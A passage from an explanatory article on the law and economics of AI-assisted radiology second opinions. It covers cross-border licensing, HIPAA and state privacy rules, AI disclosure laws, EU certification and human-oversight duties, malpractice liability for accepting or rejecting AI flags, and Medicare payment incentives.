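Patients can protect themselves by asking for the radiologist's name before they pay and looking it up on their state medical board's website.

### Patients and radiologists in different countries

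A radiologist working abroad still needs a state licence to read scans for patients in the US. Radiology Today describes RadiologyCheck.com, a service based in Bern, Switzerland, that offers patients an analysis by specialist radiologists within 24 hours. If a patient is in Texas, the radiologist needs permission to practise there, which a Swiss licence alone doesn't provide.

Under the European Union's 2011 directive on cross-border healthcare, telemedicine takes place in the member state where the provider is established. A patient in Spain who consults a radiologist in Germany is therefore legally receiving healthcare in Germany. This rule doesn't cover providers outside the EU.

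Distance also makes it harder for patients to claim compensation. They may have to sue in a foreign court, and the radiologist's insurance may exclude foreign patients. A service's terms often specify which law and courts apply. Weill Cornell's terms, for example, require disputes to be decided under New York law in New York courts.

### Uploaded scans and telling patients about AI

HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, covers health plans, companies that handle medical data for others, and providers who electronically carry out standard transactions such as insurance claims. Many patients assume it protects any medical file they upload, but a second-opinion website that takes only card payments and never deals with insurers could be outside it. USARAD also reads scans for hospitals and other facilities, so HIPAA probably applies to at least part of its work, but patients would need to check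 the privacy notice to be sure.

If HIPAA doesn't apply, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive privacy promises and require companies to report certain data breaches. Some states have their own laws, such as Washington's My Health My Data Act, which generally requires consent to collect health data that isn't needed to provide the requested service.

Reading a scan and training software on it are different uses, even when one group owns both the reading service and the software. Under HIPAA, a provider can use a scan for treatment without the patient's authorisation. To develop a commercial product, a company generally needs that authorisation or de-identified data. Removing the name from the DICOM header doesn't de-identify a scan if the date of birth or hospital number is still there.

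Rules on telling patients about AI differ between states. California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, requires many providers to include a disclaimer when generative AI produces a message about a patient's clinical information. The disclaimer isn't required if a licensed provider reads and reviews the message first, so a patient may never learn that AI drafted a message a radiologist reviewed. The law also doesn't cover calcium scores from HealthCCSng, because that software measures images and doesn't generate text.

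Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, requires providers to tell patients when they use AI in a healthcare service, normally no later than the date of the service. A separate Texas law requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to disclose that use and to review the records the AI creates, so physician review doesn't remove the duty to tell patients.

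A service with customers in many states would find it simplest to follow the stricter rule everywhere. It could explain the AI analysis before customers pay and mark each AI measurement in the report.

### European certification and human oversight

To sell medical software in the European Union, a manufacturer needs a CE mark, which means the manufacturer declares that the product meets EU requirements. For most diagnostic software, an independent organisation called a notified body must first check the evidence. Imaging Technology News (2025) reported in June that HealthOST had received certification under the EU's medical device regulation. Nanox's customer page shows a CE mark for HealthCCSng but none for HealthFLD.

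The regulation also applies to online services based outside Europe. It covers devices used commercially to provide a diagnostic service over the internet to people in the EU, even if nobody sells the device there. If Second Opinions used HealthFLD without a CE mark for a patient in France, it would probably break this rule, even though the software runs elsewhere.

The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that a notified body must assess. Under Article 14, the manufacturer must design the system so that a person can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, and override or stop the system. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

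A physician who approves results without being able to see the marked images would be unlikely to satisfy this duty. But the law doesn't set a minimum rejection rate or a required review time. It requires conditions that make effective oversight possible, but a hurried radiologist can still fail to use them.

The duty is not yet in force. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, an amending law of July 2026 moved the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products already subject to EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

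### Missing what the AI flagged, or approving its mistake

A wrong reading is malpractice only if the patient can show that the radiologist owed a duty of care, did worse than a competent colleague would have, and caused harm as a result. AI software creates two new ways to argue that a radiologist was careless.

The first arises when the software flags a real abnormality and the radiologist rejects or overlooks it. The patient's lawyer can then show the court a dated record of the warning. AuntMinnie reported in June 2025 that radiologists who miss an abnormality are more likely to be seen as legally culpable if AI has detected it. That report concerns how people judge blame, and a real jury would also hear expert witnesses and arguments from both sides.

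A radiologist who dismissed a correct AI alert looks worse in hindsight. Dismissing all 109 nodule alerts in the British chest CT study would have been right 99 times, but a lawsuit would concern one of the other 10. The defence would need to explain how often the tool is wrong, which is much easier if the service has kept good records.

In the second situation, the radiologist approves a wrong AI result. For example, a patient might take a high-dose statin because of a score that included valve calcium, and develop severe muscle damage. Blaming the software would be a poor defence, because HealthCCSng's clearance requires a clinician to review the scan independently. The same applies if the radiologist and the software both miss a fracture.

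A missed cancer can lead to a very large claim, while an unnecessary appointment or repeat scan rarely leads to one. A radiologist who mainly wants to avoid being sued therefore has a reason to accept doubtful AI flags, especially if the AI result stays on file, as Bernstein's chest X-ray experiment suggested. Fear of liability could weaken the review meant to protect patients from false findings.

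The short reason a radiologist records for rejecting each AI finding is also the best legal protection, because if the field is empty, someone could claim that nobody reviewed the finding.

Physician approval also protects the software maker. American courts often hold that the manufacturer of a prescription product meets its duty to warn by properly warning the physician, even if the patient never saw the warning. Nanox could argue that the radiologist should have caught an error that the instructions describe. That argument would be weaker for a hidden defect, such as an update that shifts every liver density by 10 HU. A patient who won such a case might still struggle to collect damages, given the company's doubts about its own survival.

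The reading service may argue that it isn't liable because its radiologists are independent contractors, as USARAD's are. That argument doesn't always work, because in many states a company can be liable if the patient reasonably believed that the physician worked for it. Advertising "our physicians" makes that belief more reasonable.

Services also try to limit their liability in their terms. Under Moffitt's terms, patients accept the risk that a remote physician may lack information from a physical examination. This is a fair warning, but it doesn't excuse careless reading. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), the California Supreme Court refused to enforce a liability release that a hospital had required from a patient on admission, and courts in many other states are similarly sceptical of such releases.

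Courts have so far issued few rulings on radiology AI, so nobody can confidently predict how they would divide liability among the AI's maker, the teleradiology service and the radiologist.

### Who pays for the AI analysis

Medicare payment to hospital outpatient departments for AI calcium analysis has been available since April 2026 through a pathway for new technologies. Bunkerhill, which sells the analysis, said it led the application, according to AuntMinnie. It is normal in American healthcare for a company to help create the payment for a product it sells.

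The payment is for the analysis, whether or not the result is correct or changes the patient's treatment. A hospital with thousands of suitable scans a year has a financial reason to analyse all of them, including those of patients who already take a statin or have only months to live. Medicare could reduce this incentive by requiring a record of the physician's review and of who received the result.

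Follow-up tests can bring in more money than the AI analysis. On its customer page, Nanox tells hospital networks that its software can generate revenue from "clinical work up and treatment", and lists a study from a Philadelphia hospital under headings such as "AI-Driven Procedures". Some of these tests will be useful, such as a DXA scan after a low bone reading, but heart scans for people without symptoms usually won't be. The number of extra procedures is therefore a poor measure of success.

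Patients outside the Medicare scheme often pay for AI analysis themselves. The imaging chain SimonMed sells AI calcium scoring and bone density analysis as extras to a CT scan, and tells customers that insurance doesn't cover them yet. Customers can pay from tax-free health savings accounts, which lowers the cost but isn't evidence that the analysis is worthwhile.

A second-opinion platform that charges a flat fee per report earns nothing extra from a positive finding unless it also sells the follow-up consultation.
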